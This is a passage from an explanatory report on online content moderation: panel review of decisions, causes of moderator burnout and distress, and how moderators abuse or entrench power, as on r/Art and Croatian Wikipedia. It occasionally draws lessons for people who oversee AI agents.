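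The second simulation was closer to a moderator's work. The researchers paid 34 people to apply r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness to real comments from the subreddit. The model learned from 3,280 comments with a single judgement each, and the test used 200 comments with ten judgements each. This time about 60% of cases had to go to panels to come close to the consistency of reviewing everything. The model had far less data to learn from and predicted individual votes correctly 73% of the time, compared with 82% in the first simulation. The experiments can't separate the effects of the smaller dataset, the different task and the single judgements.

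In the first simulation, selecting cases for extra review by how much disagreement the model predicted uncovered more disagreements than selecting at random, but it barely improved consistency. This is because extra reviewers add little in hard cases like those in the worked example. If five people split three to two, one picked at random has a 60% chance of being in the majority, and asking two more of the five doesn't make the majority's answer much more likely.

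Uncovering disagreement can still be useful, because moderators who keep splitting over whether "Marxist" is an insult can discuss it once and write down the answer. Later cases will then need no panel. For this reason, the version of Venire that Koshy and colleagues built recommends a panel when its model predicts that neither verdict would win 70% of the team, or that at least 80% of the team would oppose the decision just entered. Both are forms of escalation, and disagreement between a person and a machine triggers the second.

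### When reviewers share a mistake

The worked example assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. But moderators on one team read the same guidelines and have often learned from the same colleagues, so an in-joke that misleads one of them may well mislead them all.

Suppose that in a random half of the cases all three reviewers would give the same answer, right or wrong, and that in the other half they judge independently as before. Each reviewer is as accurate as before, but panels help only in the independent half. Using panels for all 1,000 cases therefore prevents 22 errors instead of 44. The number of extra reviews falls only from 1,211 to about 1,105, because a second person still has to review every case. Preventing one error then takes 50 extra reviews instead of 27.

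Rechecking unusual decisions also can't correct mistakes that the whole team makes. A model that learns from the team's past decisions will learn those mistakes and predict that everyone agrees with the wrong answer.

The way a team collects votes can also create shared mistakes. Venire hides earlier votes until a moderator has voted, which helps keep the votes independent. But it lets moderators see the model's predictions, and if three people all follow the same prediction, their three votes are worth little more than one. Koshy and colleagues recognise this risk. In their trial, six moderators from other subreddits used the system for about 20 minutes as if they had just joined r/ChangeMyView. Three said the predictions didn't sway their verdicts, and two tried to make up their own minds before looking at them. Most said they used the predictions to decide whether to start a panel, as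 the designers intended. But people often don't notice when something has influenced them, so these self-reports are weak evidence about whether the predictions swayed their verdicts.

### Consistency and correctness

Shared mistakes also make a team look better than it is when it is judged by its disagreement rate. In the worked example, two independent reviewers disagree on 21% of cases. When half of their answers are shared, they disagree on about 10.5%, although each still makes 155 errors.

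The studies in this section measure consistency, meaning whether similar cases get the same decision whoever handles them. A team can be consistent and still make decisions that are wrong by some outside standard, and these studies don't test for that. Alipour and colleagues treat the last action in the log as the correct answer, and the Venire simulations use the raters' majority decision. Consistency is still valuable in itself, since members resent losing a post when a similar one stays up, and they can't learn rules that change with the moderator on duty.

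On r/ChangeMyView, the moderators agreed with each other more than with the members. For the 2023 study, 798 members said what they would do with comments that other members had reported. Most supported the written rules, but the correlation between their opinions and the moderators' decisions was only 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the rule. One rule requires direct replies to a post to challenge the poster's view. Members expected moderators to remove 39% of the comments reported under it, but the moderators had removed 80%.

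Pairs of members disagreed on 28% of the comments that the moderators had also judged, twice the moderators' own rate, so the members' views don't supply a correct answer either. For a question such as whether a remark is hostile, there may be no standard beyond what the community decides, and a panel can then at most represent that community fairly. Other questions, such as whether the owner of the repair shop wrote the glowing review, have factual answers.

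Many decisions about AI agents depend on facts, such as whether a folder holds the only copy of some data. An organisation can check these decisions against what happened, so it doesn't need to use agreement among overseers to measure their accuracy. The same arithmetic applies to panels of overseers, but the disagreement rates from Reddit are weak evidence of how often overseers would be wrong.

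### Workload and delay

Before building Venire, Koshy and colleagues interviewed eight Reddit moderators about the idea. Most wanted consistent decisions, and some already used informal versions of panel review. In r/ChangeMyView, two moderators had to agree on certain removals. Four thought the system would help train new moderators, who could act with more confidence if they knew colleagues would catch their mistakes.

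Five worried about the extra work, three of them particularly about false alarms. Several thought the load would be manageable if disagreements were rare. But in the more realistic simulation, 60% of cases had to go to panels, which means at least 600 extra reviews for every 1,000 cases before any tie-breaks. A team with a backlog might do more good by spending that time on reports nobody has looked at yet.

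Three moderators raised the problem of delay. One said that if an answer takes three days, people have moved on from the post and the decision no longer matters. Another suggested letting the first decision take effect and using the panel for appeals. The panel would then review decisions afterwards instead of approving them in advance, which suits decisions that are easy to reverse.

Koshy and colleagues had not yet tried Venire in a live community, so its effect on real workloads is unknown. Four of the moderators suspected that the panels might go unused, in some cases because people seldom doubt their own decisions. One moderator, who had a full-time job and a child, questioned whether consensus was worth the effort. This moderator didn't always agree with the other moderator's decisions, but agreed often enough, and thought the community was better for it.

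## Why do moderators burn out and quit?

At least four sources of strain drive volunteer moderators to quit: the volume of work, disturbing content, hostility from the people they moderate, and conflict with fellow moderators. A remedy for one may do nothing for another, or make it worse. Recruiting more moderators, for example, can spread the work but also create more opportunities for conflict among them.

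### Conflict within the team

*Why do volunteer content moderators quit?* (Schöpke-Gonzalez et al., 2022) surveyed volunteers who moderated Facebook groups and subreddits, and tested whether people's reasons for quitting were correlated with psychological distress, demographics or features of the community. Distress was related to those reasons, and it came from struggles with other moderators, harmful behaviour by team leaders and too little time. *Volunteer content moderators are likely to experience burnout, new study suggests* (2023), a summary from the researchers' own department, the University of Michigan School of Information, adds daily exposure to toxic behaviour to these causes. It also quotes the researchers' comparison of moderators with crisis-line volunteers, who experience many of the same kinds of distress.

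Most of this trouble starts inside the team. A moderator who joins to help may be the reason another leaves. Conflict with the team's leader is probably the hardest to escape. On Reddit, the head moderator can remove anyone who complains, so a junior moderator may see no option but to quit.

A correlation can't show which came first. People already worn out by the workload may quarrel more, and people who left after a quarrel may remember the whole job as worse than it was. But *Volunteer Retention, Burnout and Dropout in Online Voluntary Organizations* (2018), which surveyed more than 100 of English Wikipedia's most prolific editors, similarly found that conflict between people was a highly significant factor in their cutting back or leaving. Many of them may never have moderated anything, but they too were unpaid and had to agree with strangers about shared work.

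Colleagues seem to help paid moderators cope. In an anonymous survey reported in *Content moderator coping strategies*, most respondents sought support from colleagues, which was associated with lower distress and fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from witnessing other people's suffering. *Content Moderators’ Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online*, by Spence, Harrison and colleagues, reports much the same from 11 moderators exposed to child sexual abuse material at work. The contrast with volunteers may arise because volunteers write their own rules and decide who joins the team, which gives them far more to argue about than paid moderators, who mostly apply a policy that somebody else wrote.

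Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues point out that research has focused on making toxic content easier to detect or less upsetting to look at. They suggest that volunteers may also need help handling disputes with each other. There appears to be no trial of such help.

### A few people do most of the work

Moderators run short of time partly because of how teams divide the work. In *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) collected private moderation logs covering more than 900 moderators across 126 subreddits. Bots took 73% of the recorded actions. To see how evenly people shared the rest, they calculated a Gini index for each of the 36 subreddits with at least ten human moderators. The index is 0 when everyone does the same amount and approaches 1 when one person does everything. The median was 0.74, and the most equal team scored 0.47.

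In one large news subreddit, a single moderator did 72% of the work. If that person quit, the others would together have to do about three and a half times as much as before.

Much of the work is also invisible to members. In the median subreddit, 43% of human moderators' actions, such as approving posts, dismissing reports and banning people, left almost no public trace. Members notice removals, but a moderator who spends an evening approving good posts that a filter wrongly caught will get little credit for it.

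Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, used the same logs to estimate how long this work takes. They timed each action from the end of the previous one. If more than 60 seconds had passed, they assumed the moderator had taken a break and gave the action that person's typical time for the task. They then used a statistical model to estimate that the 21,522 moderators they judged active on Reddit in 2020 together worked at least 466 hours a day. At $20 an hour, the median rate that US freelancers advertised for similar work, this was worth $3.4 million a year, or about 3% of Reddit's revenue in 2019. At the median rate in the Philippines, it was worth $1 million a year.

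Moderators' time was as concentrated as their actions. The busiest 10% of moderators in the logs accounted for 68% of the time spent moderating, and each spent between 3 and 40 minutes a day. Half of all the moderators spent ten seconds a day or less.

These figures are far below what moderators report. Of the 110 moderators whom Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed about the moderation queue, 57 said they spent at least six hours a week on moderation, and 14 of those said more than 20. Six hours a week is over 50 minutes a day, more than the logs show for even the busiest moderators. The survey explains part of the gap, because it drew keen moderators, many of them running several subreddits, and relied on their own estimates. But the logs also leave out time spent answering modmail or debating decisions with colleagues, and the method discards any long pause to read a thread, so Li and colleagues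 present their total as a minimum. The missing time includes the arguments with other moderators that feature prominently in the quitting survey.

The logs also don't show that the busiest moderators are the most likely to burn out. Some people probably do the most work because they enjoy it.

### Choosing what to do first

When moderators have more work than time, they have to decide what can wait. A little over half of the queue users in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey at least sometimes worked through the list in order. Some started with the newest items because those discussions were still going on. Others started with the oldest, either to be fair or to avoid leaving legitimate posts waiting for a decision.

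The rest of the advice conflicted too. Some moderators put members' reports ahead of anything a bot had flagged, because a person had bothered to complain. Others started with the bots' removals so that they could quickly restore anything removed by mistake. One told newcomers to handle members' reports first, but described doing something different. Some prioritized posts because more people see them, while others prioritized comments because they are more likely to contain personal attacks.

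A few moderators tried to reduce their future workload. They looked for clusters of reports, which often meant that a whole thread was getting out of hand, and locked the thread before dealing with individual comments. Others handled contentious posts early to prevent repeated reports and complaints.

Reddit's software sometimes makes moderating harder. One moderator wanted to see members' reports before automated ones but couldn't get the sorting to work, so they sorted by newest instead. Another complained that an item vanishes from the queue after a single action, even if the moderator still needs to lock the thread and ban the author. The survey didn't measure whether any of these habits or annoyances affected stress.

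Neither software nor recruitment is a straightforward remedy for volume. A filter that holds back doubtful posts also creates work for whoever has to check them. In one subreddit that Li and colleagues studied, AutoModerator removed 0.9 comments for every comment posted, and people had to screen the removed comments for approval. Weld and colleagues measured how members felt about recruitment, but not whether it helped the existing moderators. A recruit who does very little won't relieve the person doing 72% of the work.

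### Hostility from the people they moderate

In *‘Custodian of Online Communities’*, Tabassum, Mackey and Lerner (2024) studied how moderators deal with abuse by analysing 115 threads from r/ModSupport and r/modhelp, two subreddits where moderators ask for help. They chose threads about hate and harassment, so the study shows what forms hostility takes but not how common it is.

Attackers flooded communities with spam, false reports and downvotes. Some also targeted moderators personally. One user sent a moderation team 30 harassing messages in a minute. Another combined a moderator's name with an obscenity to make a username, attacked whatever she posted anywhere online, and promised to continue until she deleted her account.

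Moderators mostly wanted practical help. In 63 threads they asked for advice, in 31 they asked how Reddit's features or policies worked, and in 13 they asked the company for new tools. Some threads included more than one of these requests. In another 14, moderators only vented their frustration with Reddit.

Other moderators offered information in 108 of the threads and emotional support in 27. In 38, somebody provided or offered something more tangible, such as ready-made AutoModerator code for filtering slurs. People often suggested that posters with a stalker keep a separate account for moderating. But in 71 threads at least one person told the poster to take the problem to Reddit's staff, whose failure to respond was often part of the complaint. Some advice also meant more work, such as reporting every instance of abuse or leaving false reports in the queue as evidence. Tabassum and colleagues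 didn't test whether the support made anyone less distressed or less likely to quit.

AppealMod, a system that researchers designed with Reddit moderators, is a remedy with better evidence. It asks banned users who appeal to provide more information before a moderator sees their case. The researchers tested it in a four-month randomised experiment in a community of more than 29 million users. Many people abandoned their appeals when asked for more information, so moderators saw only 30% of all appeals and under 10% of the toxically worded ones. They still granted roughly as many appeals as in the control group, which suggests that few people with a good case gave up. AppealMod reduced both workload and exposure to abuse, but the experiment doesn't show whether either reduction keeps moderators from quitting.

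### Disturbing content and paid moderators

The best measurements of distress come from paid moderators, many of whom work for outsourcing companies and review reported content all day. Two recent surveys both used the CORE-10, a questionnaire with ten questions about the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. A total of 25 or more indicates severe distress.

In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company serving the entertainment industry. The high response rate makes it less likely that only the most distressed took part. The average distress score was 10.7, and 24.4% of respondents had moderate distress or worse.

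After adjustment for age, sex, location and time in the job, moderators who saw distressing content daily had an average score of 16.9, compared with 12.7 for those who saw it weekly or monthly and 12.3 for those who saw it less often. Nearly all of the difference is between daily and less frequent exposure, although Spence and DeMarco describe the pattern as a dose–response effect.

*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much worse distress among 134 current and former moderators in Africa, most of whom had worked on content from Meta or TikTok. Their average score was 21.9, and 55% were in the top two bands, "moderate-to-severe" and "severe". The 24.4% in the other survey also includes people with only moderate distress, so the gap is wider than the difference between the percentages.

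The cause of the gap is unclear. About two thirds of the African moderators saw distressing content several times a day, while only 29% of those at the entertainment company saw it daily. The African survey also recruited through moderators' online groups, and 62% of its respondents had already left the job. Even the comparison with the general population is uncertain. Abdelkadir and colleagues give that population's average as 9.9, which would make the entertainment company's moderators close to average, while Spence and DeMarco cite a study that put it at 4.7.

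Among the TikTok moderators in the African survey, former moderators averaged 21.1 and current ones 17.2. (The paper says that 47% of all TikTok moderators were in the top two bands, but that figure is for former moderators only. Its counts give 38% overall.) Abdelkadir and colleagues see the gap between the averages as evidence of lasting harm. It could also mean that the most distressed people leave first, and a survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

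Pay and working conditions also matter. In the study's statistical model, going from the lowest to the highest of seven levels of exposure would add about 5.4 points to the distress score. Former moderators who had found other work scored 4.1 points lower than those who hadn't. In interviews, people described expired work permits that left them afraid of the police, and confidentiality agreements that stopped them from talking about their work. One had to keep refreshing an empty queue so that the monitoring software would count him as busy.

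Abdelkadir and colleagues quote a December 2024 report in The Guardian that more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder, which the report attributed to graphic content including murders and child sexual abuse. These diagnoses establish serious illness in a large group, but not how common the disorder is among moderators generally. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court ruling that a moderator's mental health condition was due to work. The Kenyan moderators' dispute with Meta was continuing in November 2026, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026).

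### What helps with disturbing content?

Employers usually offer counselling and other wellbeing services. At the entertainment company, moderators who used them had slightly fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than those who didn't (46.4 versus 50.5 on a scale from 17 to 85), but the two groups didn't differ significantly in general distress. Moderators chose whether to use the services, so the comparison doesn't test whether the services work. Most respondents said the services made them feel heard or valued.

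Trust in the counsellors seems to matter. Moderators with at least some concern about confidentiality averaged 16.9 on the distress scale, compared with 11.8 for the rest. All 15 moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed in Africa found their employers' programmes unhelpful, and many said that what they told counsellors reached managers. Counselling was also in short supply. One moderator calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 people a day, on a shift of more than 200.

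Other remedies are meant to make the content itself less disturbing. Some moderation software greys out parts of an image, but several of the African moderators considered this ineffective. One explained that she had to see the image clearly to identify the violation, and that mistakes counted against her accuracy score. A controlled test might still find some benefit. Moderators wanted software to remove the worst material without human review, and to sort the rest by type so they would know what to expect.

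Another experiment tested whether looking at pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks would reduce the harm to moderators. More than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented posts, and the pictures had little effect. People who had moderated for longer had stronger negative reactions, and the researchers concluded that this accumulated strain probably cancelled out most of the pictures' benefit.

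Rotating people between types of content is a plausible remedy, since the harm seems to be concentrated among those with daily exposure. Spence and DeMarco say that rotation and compulsory breaks have been shown to reduce distress, but they cite a journalist's investigation of working conditions, which is much weaker evidence than a trial. The evidence for peer support is correlational, and people who are coping well may find it easier to talk to their colleagues.

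### Which of these pressures would overseers of AI agents face?

Volume is the cause of burnout most likely to carry over to agent oversight. Agents can produce requests and logs day and night, faster than any person can read them. The resulting stress is different from approval fatigue, a loss of scrutiny that can affect someone who feels well. Oversight work may also be shared as unevenly as moderation. A company with ten named overseers could check its logs to see whether one of them is making most of the decisions and, if so, plan for that person's absence.

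Most overseers would see little disturbing content, because the typical agent works on things like code, documents and bookings. People who supervise agents that handle abuse reports or similar material would be exceptions. Other jobs in AI do involve such content. Abdelkadir and colleagues note that Kenyan moderators labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for ChatGPT's safety screening.

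Overseers of AI agents would probably face less hostility than Reddit moderators do. An agent won't harass the person who halted it, though a colleague who needed its work or a customer whose order it was processing may be angry. Overseers inside a company deal mainly with people who use their real names and have the same employer, which should prevent the worst abuse that moderators get from anonymous users. Overseers who hear appeals from the public would have less protection, and a system like AppealMod might help them.

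Conflict among colleagues could arise wherever several people hold overlapping powers, for instance if one overseer stops an agent and another restarts it. A manager who resents interruptions could do the same kind of damage as a bad head moderator. But employees can't quit as easily as volunteers, because they would lose their income. An overseer who is afraid of the manager may keep the job but no longer halt agents, and counting resignations wouldn't reveal the problem.

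## How do moderators abuse or entrench power, and what has checked them?

Moderators misuse their position in three main ways. One person may use ordinary powers arbitrarily, for instance by banning someone out of irritation. A community's early leaders may entrench themselves by keeping its senior posts to themselves as it grows. And a small group with shared aims may capture a self-governing community by taking control of its offices and using them for its own ends.

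These failures have different remedies. A second moderator can reverse a ban made in irritation, but is no help if both moderators belong to the group that has captured the community. Nobody appears to have measured how common any of these failures is. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, which are more useful for understanding how moderators got away with abuse than for estimating how often they do.

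### One moderator closes r/Art

r/Art is the largest art forum on Reddit, with about 22 million members in November 2025. Late that month, the artist Hayden Clay replied to a member who had shown interest in his work and mentioned that prints were available. A moderator treated this as self-promotion, which the subreddit's rules forbid. The moderator removed everything Clay had posted there, banned him permanently and blocked him from messaging the team.

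Members protested, and the subreddit closed, reopened with heavy restrictions and closed again. An automated account then announced that the entire moderation team would resign. Some news outlets reported a mass resignation, but the other moderators had made no such decision. As Bennett reported in *Reddit makes major change to powerful mods amid r/Art drama* (2025), the head moderator had locked the forum and removed the rest of the team. The same moderator had imposed the original ban, and posted the resignation announcement after removing the others. The subreddit recruited a new team a few days later.

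Reddit's seniority system made this possible. Moderators rank by when they joined the team, and each can remove only those who joined later. In a team of ten, the second moderator can remove eight colleagues and the ninth can remove one. Only Reddit's staff can remove the first, as an employee confirmed in a 2023 message reported in The Verge's *Reddit is trying to calm moderator fears*.

Without the ranking, a newcomer could seize a community by removing the people who built it. But the ranking also meant that r/Art's other moderators, who shared in everyday decisions, could overrule the head moderator only for as long as the head moderator let them stay. Any of them with the usual powers could have lifted Clay's ban, but the head moderator could then have removed whoever did so.

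Moderators can make arbitrary decisions without malice. In September 2026, the administrator of Squidge Images, an image-hosting service, apologised for deleting the images of five users, one of them by accident. The administrator called the deletion unjustified and a "knee-jerk reaction" in *The Whole Squidge Images Debacle, A Post-Mortem* (2026). The apology came one day after the deletion, so even a compulsory overnight delay might have prevented the mistake.

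### Do early leaders hold on to power?

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in the early twentieth century that large voluntary organisations tend to become oligarchies, which he called the "iron law of oligarchy". In his account, a few leaders come to monopolise authority and then develop interests that differ from the members'.

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested whether the iron law of oligarchy holds for wikis, websites that their users write together. They analysed every edit to 683 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, a commercial company, from the company's founding in 2004 until April 2010. If open participation prevents oligarchy, it should have done so on these wikis, where anyone could create an account and contribute.

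Shaw and Hill derived three predictions from Michels. The first two in the table concern the leaders' monopoly on authority, and the third concerns their separate interests. Undoing a newcomer's edit may just be quality control, so Shaw and Hill counted how often administrators undid the work of experienced contributors.

| Prediction for a growing wiki | What the model held constant | Result |
|---|---|---|
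| It becomes less likely to appoint a new administrator | Other measured features of the wiki | For each one-unit rise in the logarithm of registered contributors, the odds were 0.81 times as high |
| Administrators do more of the administrative work | Total edits to administrative pages | 1% more accounts went with 3% more administrative edits by administrators |
| Administrators undo more edits by experienced contributors | Total edits by experienced contributors that week | 1% more accounts went with 5% more of these reversals |

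If the study used natural logarithms, a one-unit rise means the number of contributors grew about 2.7 times. A wiki whose number of contributors grew tenfold would then have about 40% lower odds of appointing a new administrator.

The sizes of the other two results are hard to take literally, so it is safer to rely on their direction. If every 1% rise in accounts brought 3% more administrative edits by administrators, doubling a wiki's accounts would multiply those edits by almost eight. But the model holds the total number of administrative edits constant, so this could happen only on a wiki where administrators had been making less than about an eighth of the total.

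Each pattern could also have an innocent explanation. A wiki that already has enough administrators doesn't need to appoint more. A mature wiki may have higher standards, giving administrators good reasons to undo more edits. Shaw and Hill counted reversals without judging whether each was justified. But together the patterns point towards entrenchment, because on average a small group present from the beginning held the formal posts, did more of the administrative work and increasingly overruled other experienced people. The iron law is at most a tendency, since some of the wikis looked much more democratic than others.

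### How a group captured Croatian Wikipedia

Entrenched leaders can still run a community well, but the small group of administrators who controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia from at least 2011 until 2020 used it to spread far-right bias and disinformation (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023, *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*). For example, Croatia's fascist regime ran a concentration camp at Jasenovac during the Second World War, which the Croatian edition called a "collection and labor camp" between 2017 and 2020. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp.

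Each language edition of Wikipedia writes most of its own rules and chooses its own administrators. Local "bureaucrats" can appoint and remove administrators. Local "checkusers" can see technical data about accounts, such as internet addresses, which helps them catch one person posing as several.

Between 2005 and 2007, the founders of the Croatian edition became much less active, and a second generation of administrators took over. For a time, one of the new group's leaders was practically the only active bureaucrat, so anyone who wanted to become an administrator needed a good relationship with that person's circle.

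Another leader set up private chats on Discord and Telegram, where the group agreed on its position before presenting it to everyone else. A steward, an elected volunteer with powers across all the editions, told the researchers that this leader also installed friendly administrators and two checkusers. One of the checkusers later fabricated data to try to clear a member of the group. The group also rigged administrator elections with false accounts, which checkusers would normally expose.

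The group then used its powers against critics. When one editor pointed out the edition's far-right bias, an administrator blocked them for hate speech. Another editor said administrators repeatedly deleted contributions on LGBT subjects over technicalities of language or style. Many people stopped editing, so fewer were left to object.

One long-standing editor compared the administrators to medieval lords and said "the only thing they fear is that another admin will step in". A team provides this protection only if some member with the power to step in is willing to, and nobody is when the members are aligned and choose their successors. A panel vote fails for the same reason, and so would a rota of AI overseers who all owed their posts to one manager. On Croatian Wikipedia, extra administrators made the group stronger because each one could also block critics.

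### Why the neighbouring editions escaped

Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian are closely related national varieties of one language, and each has its own Wikipedia. A fourth edition, in Serbo-Croatian, serves speakers of all three. All four editions run on the same software and have shown some degree of nationalist bias, but only the Croatian edition's community lost control of its institutions.

The Serbo-Croatian and Bosnian editions were less tempting targets for a nationalist group. Since 2016, people have read the Croatian and Serbian editions on about four million devices a month each, compared with two million for the Serbo-Croatian edition and one million for the Bosnian. The Serbo-Croatian edition would also have been less receptive to nationalists because it attracted editors who were tired of national quarrels. An editor from the Serbian edition described it as a place for outcasts.

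Serbian Wikipedia is the most useful comparison with Croatian Wikipedia because it was an equally attractive target. One of the Serbian edition's founders said that, early on, anyone who kept editing for a month became an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months became a bureaucrat. This brought in people with different views. Another editor put the split between liberals and right-wingers at about 50-50, and a third thought the mixture helped people intervene before quarrels escalated.

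The Serbian edition also wrote down a procedure for removing administrators, while the Croatian edition's page on administrators still had none in June 2021. Voters in the Serbian edition's administrator elections must have had an account for at least three months and have made a certain number of recent edits, which makes it harder to rig a vote with new accounts. Wikimedia Serbia, a registered non-profit association, supports the Serbian edition from outside. Such associations don't usually control articles, but their public work makes a takeover more likely to be noticed.

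Kharazian and colleagues conclude that the risk of capture is highest when a project is valuable to control, recruits its leaders from a closed circle and relies on personal relationships instead of written rules. This is plausible, but the Croatian and Serbian editions differed in both openness and rules, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The Serbian edition also has more potential editors, since Serbian has 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian has 4.9 million. Capture may also cause the lack of rules, since administrators who have captured a project have a strong incentive not to write rules for removing themselves.

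Opening senior posts this widely also carries a risk. If two months of editing is enough to become a bureaucrat, a patient group of nationalists could qualify as easily as anyone else. The Serbian policy may have worked because it started early and brought in a mixed group before any faction had organised. A community that opened its senior posts after a faction had formed might hand them to that faction.

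The account also comes mainly from the group's opponents. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people, five of whom worked primarily on the Croatian edition. The team also contacted two former administrators who had reportedly played key roles in the capture, but neither replied. None of the researchers speaks the language fluently, so they held the interviews in English and used machine translation to check them against public discussions. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how the capture looked to those who resisted it than of what the group intended.

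### How the capture ended

The abuse was publicly known long before anyone stopped it. Editors set out their complaints on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers from all the Wikipedia editions coordinate their work, and the regional news outlet Balkan Insight reported on the Jasenovac article in 2018. By 2020, volunteers had got many of the administrators removed and the worst offenders banned from Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, published its own assessment in 2021, after most of this had happened.

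Ending the group's control probably required authority from outside the edition, because the group held the local posts that could remove an administrator. Wikipedia's other editions had that authority all along, but they normally leave each community to govern itself. That restraint lets small communities make their own rules, but it also allowed the group to stay in control for about nine years.

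The damage outlasted the group. A newer administrator said that fighting vandalism left little time for developing rules. In October 2022, a policy on when administrators may block people was still a proposal. But another editor said that contributors could work normally again, and the new administrators had welcomed an article on minority languages that would have been impossible before.

Outside intervention sometimes achieves less. Editors of Azerbaijani Wikipedia made similar complaints about blocks, false accounts and decisions made in private chats. The case closed in July 2019 with the removal of one administrator, and a steward acknowledged that the deeper problems remained.

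### Does the software favour one-person rule?

The media scholar Nathan Schneider argues that communities drift towards this kind of rule partly because of their software. According to Kharazian and colleagues, he argues that most online communities run on systems that encourage an "implicit feudalism", in which a few users with extra privileges hold the power. He considers this the dominant form of governance across digital platforms.

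r/Art fits the description well. Reddit's software places a subreddit's founder above all later moderators and sets no term of office. A subreddit that wants to be democratic has to make its own arrangements, and its head moderator can ignore the result. In the cycling subreddit from the first section, members could vote by nine to one to replace the head moderator, and nothing would happen unless the head moderator agreed or Reddit stepped in.

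The four Wikipedias used the same software but had different outcomes, which complicates the argument. The software made capture possible on all of them, but where it happened seems to have depended on the choice of leaders and rules. Kharazian and colleagues also quote Grimmelmann, who doubts that better software could remove the problem, because technical powers matter only where people already have social power over one another.

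*The Federalists of the Internet?* (Marrazzo, 2023) describes Reddit's design more favourably, comparing it to a federal system and arguing that central moderation would wrongly force every community to follow the same rules. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Reddit is fairly federal in how it treats subreddits, but each subreddit can be feudal inside. The main protection for a member who dislikes a subreddit's head moderator is then the freedom to join another subreddit.

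### Limiting how many communities one person runs

Reddit's most direct attempt to spread power among moderators is a limit of five high-traffic communities per person, announced in September 2025. Under the original timetable, moderators at or above the limit could not join another large community's team from 1 December, and those above it had until 31 March 2026 to comply. Reddit would then remove anyone still over the limit, starting with the communities where they were least active, as Harding described in *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again* (2025). Moderators could apply for an exemption or stay on as advisers who could see a team's work but not act.

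Accounts differ on which communities count. Harding gives the threshold as 100,000 monthly visitors. A later announcement, which Otter quotes on the discussion network Lemmy, counts only communities with more than 100,000 weekly visitors and describes a six-month phased rollout. A weekly threshold is more lenient, because many communities that reach 100,000 people in a month don't reach that many in a week. Reddit may have changed the rule, or the early reports may have misread it, since the company was also introducing a new count of weekly visitors, averaged over 28 days.

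Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, justified the limit by arguing that distinct communities need distinct leaders, in a post reproduced in *Reddit’s CEO says r/popular sucks, and it’s going away*. Some users welcomed the limit as a way to deal with "power mods", people who moderate so many subreddits that they influence the whole site. One moderator who would lose positions conceded that a few people had held posts in hundreds of subreddits, done no work and lorded it over everyone else. But a Reddit spokesperson said the change was structural and not a judgement on any particular moderators.

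The moderators who spoke to Harding mostly worried about losing experienced volunteers. One predicted that many subreddits would have no one left who knows how to moderate efficiently, and that some would lose their only moderators from minority groups. Another saw the limit partly as punishment for earlier protests against the company. Removing moderators first from the communities where they do the least work should reduce the loss of labour, but a moderator who rarely acts may still be the one others ask about hard cases.

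Reddit said less than 0.1% of active moderators are affected. Harding calculates this as 600 people, using a daily average of more than 60,000 active moderators in December 2023, but 0.1% of 60,000 is 60. The true figure could be higher than 60, because more people moderate over a month than on any one day.

There appears to be no study of the limit's effects. Bennett's article links it to the chaos at r/Art, but Reddit had announced it two months earlier, and it would not have prevented what happened there, because the head moderator needed control of only one subreddit. The limit restricts how widely one person can hold power across Reddit, but doesn't reduce their power within each community.

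### Publishing what moderators do

A public moderation log lets members see who removed what, but each subreddit's moderators choose whether to publish one. Nobody seems to have tested whether publishing a log makes moderators behave better. Moderators who choose to publish one are probably more careful to begin with, so comparing them with those who don't would not show whether the log itself had an effect.

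At r/Art, a log could have shown at once that a single account had removed all the other moderators, which would have contradicted the announcement of a mass resignation. But it would not have given anyone the power to reverse those removals.

Croatian Wikipedia shows the limits of openness more clearly. Wikipedia keeps a public history of every article, so anyone who read Croatian could see what the administrators were doing to the page on Jasenovac. Critics used these records as evidence, but the administrators stayed in control for years. They also made their real decisions in private chats, which a log of edits and blocks would not capture.

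Reddit is testing a smaller step, the automatic notices to authors described in the first section. According to Releasebot, the test excludes comments and anything AutoModerator removes, so it doesn't cover most removals on Reddit.

Outsiders may find it harder to collect their own records in future. In *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (2026), Heer quotes the company's plans to stop supporting RSS, a format for automatic feeds, in November 2026 and, in March 2027, to end the remaining public access to its API, which lets outside programs read the site and post to it. Reddit has promised alternatives for moderators' own tools, but researchers and members who want to monitor moderators independently will depend more on what the company allows.

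### Elections and recall

Elections don't necessarily stop capture. The group on Croatian Wikipedia rigged them. The Serbian edition's rules on who may vote address this problem, but they also exclude genuine newcomers, who may have the most reason to complain about those in charge.

Recall, which lets a community remove someone during their time in office, is a more direct check on entrenchment. English Wikipedia has a recall procedure. A steward described a similar one on a medium-sized edition, where any member who has lost confidence in an administrator can start a process that ends in a new vote.

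It matters whether that vote is to keep an administrator or to remove one. If an administrator must win 70% support to stay, for example, just over 30% of voters can remove them. If opponents must win 70% to remove the administrator, just over 30% can keep them in office. A well-organised minority could therefore drive out good administrators under the first rule, especially those who make necessary but unpopular decisions, and protect its own leaders under the second.

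Researchers do not seem to have measured whether recall makes Wikipedia's administrators more careful or discourages people from taking the job. The Serbian edition's experience is consistent with removal rules helping, but the edition had too many other advantages to attribute its success to those rules alone.

Reddit has no equivalent. In June 2023, while many moderators were protesting against his policies, Huffman suggested that the company might let users vote moderators out. Many moderators saw the idea as a threat because it came from the person they were protesting against. A Reddit employee soon told moderators that no such tool existed and that the company had no plans to build one.

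### Appeals to someone else

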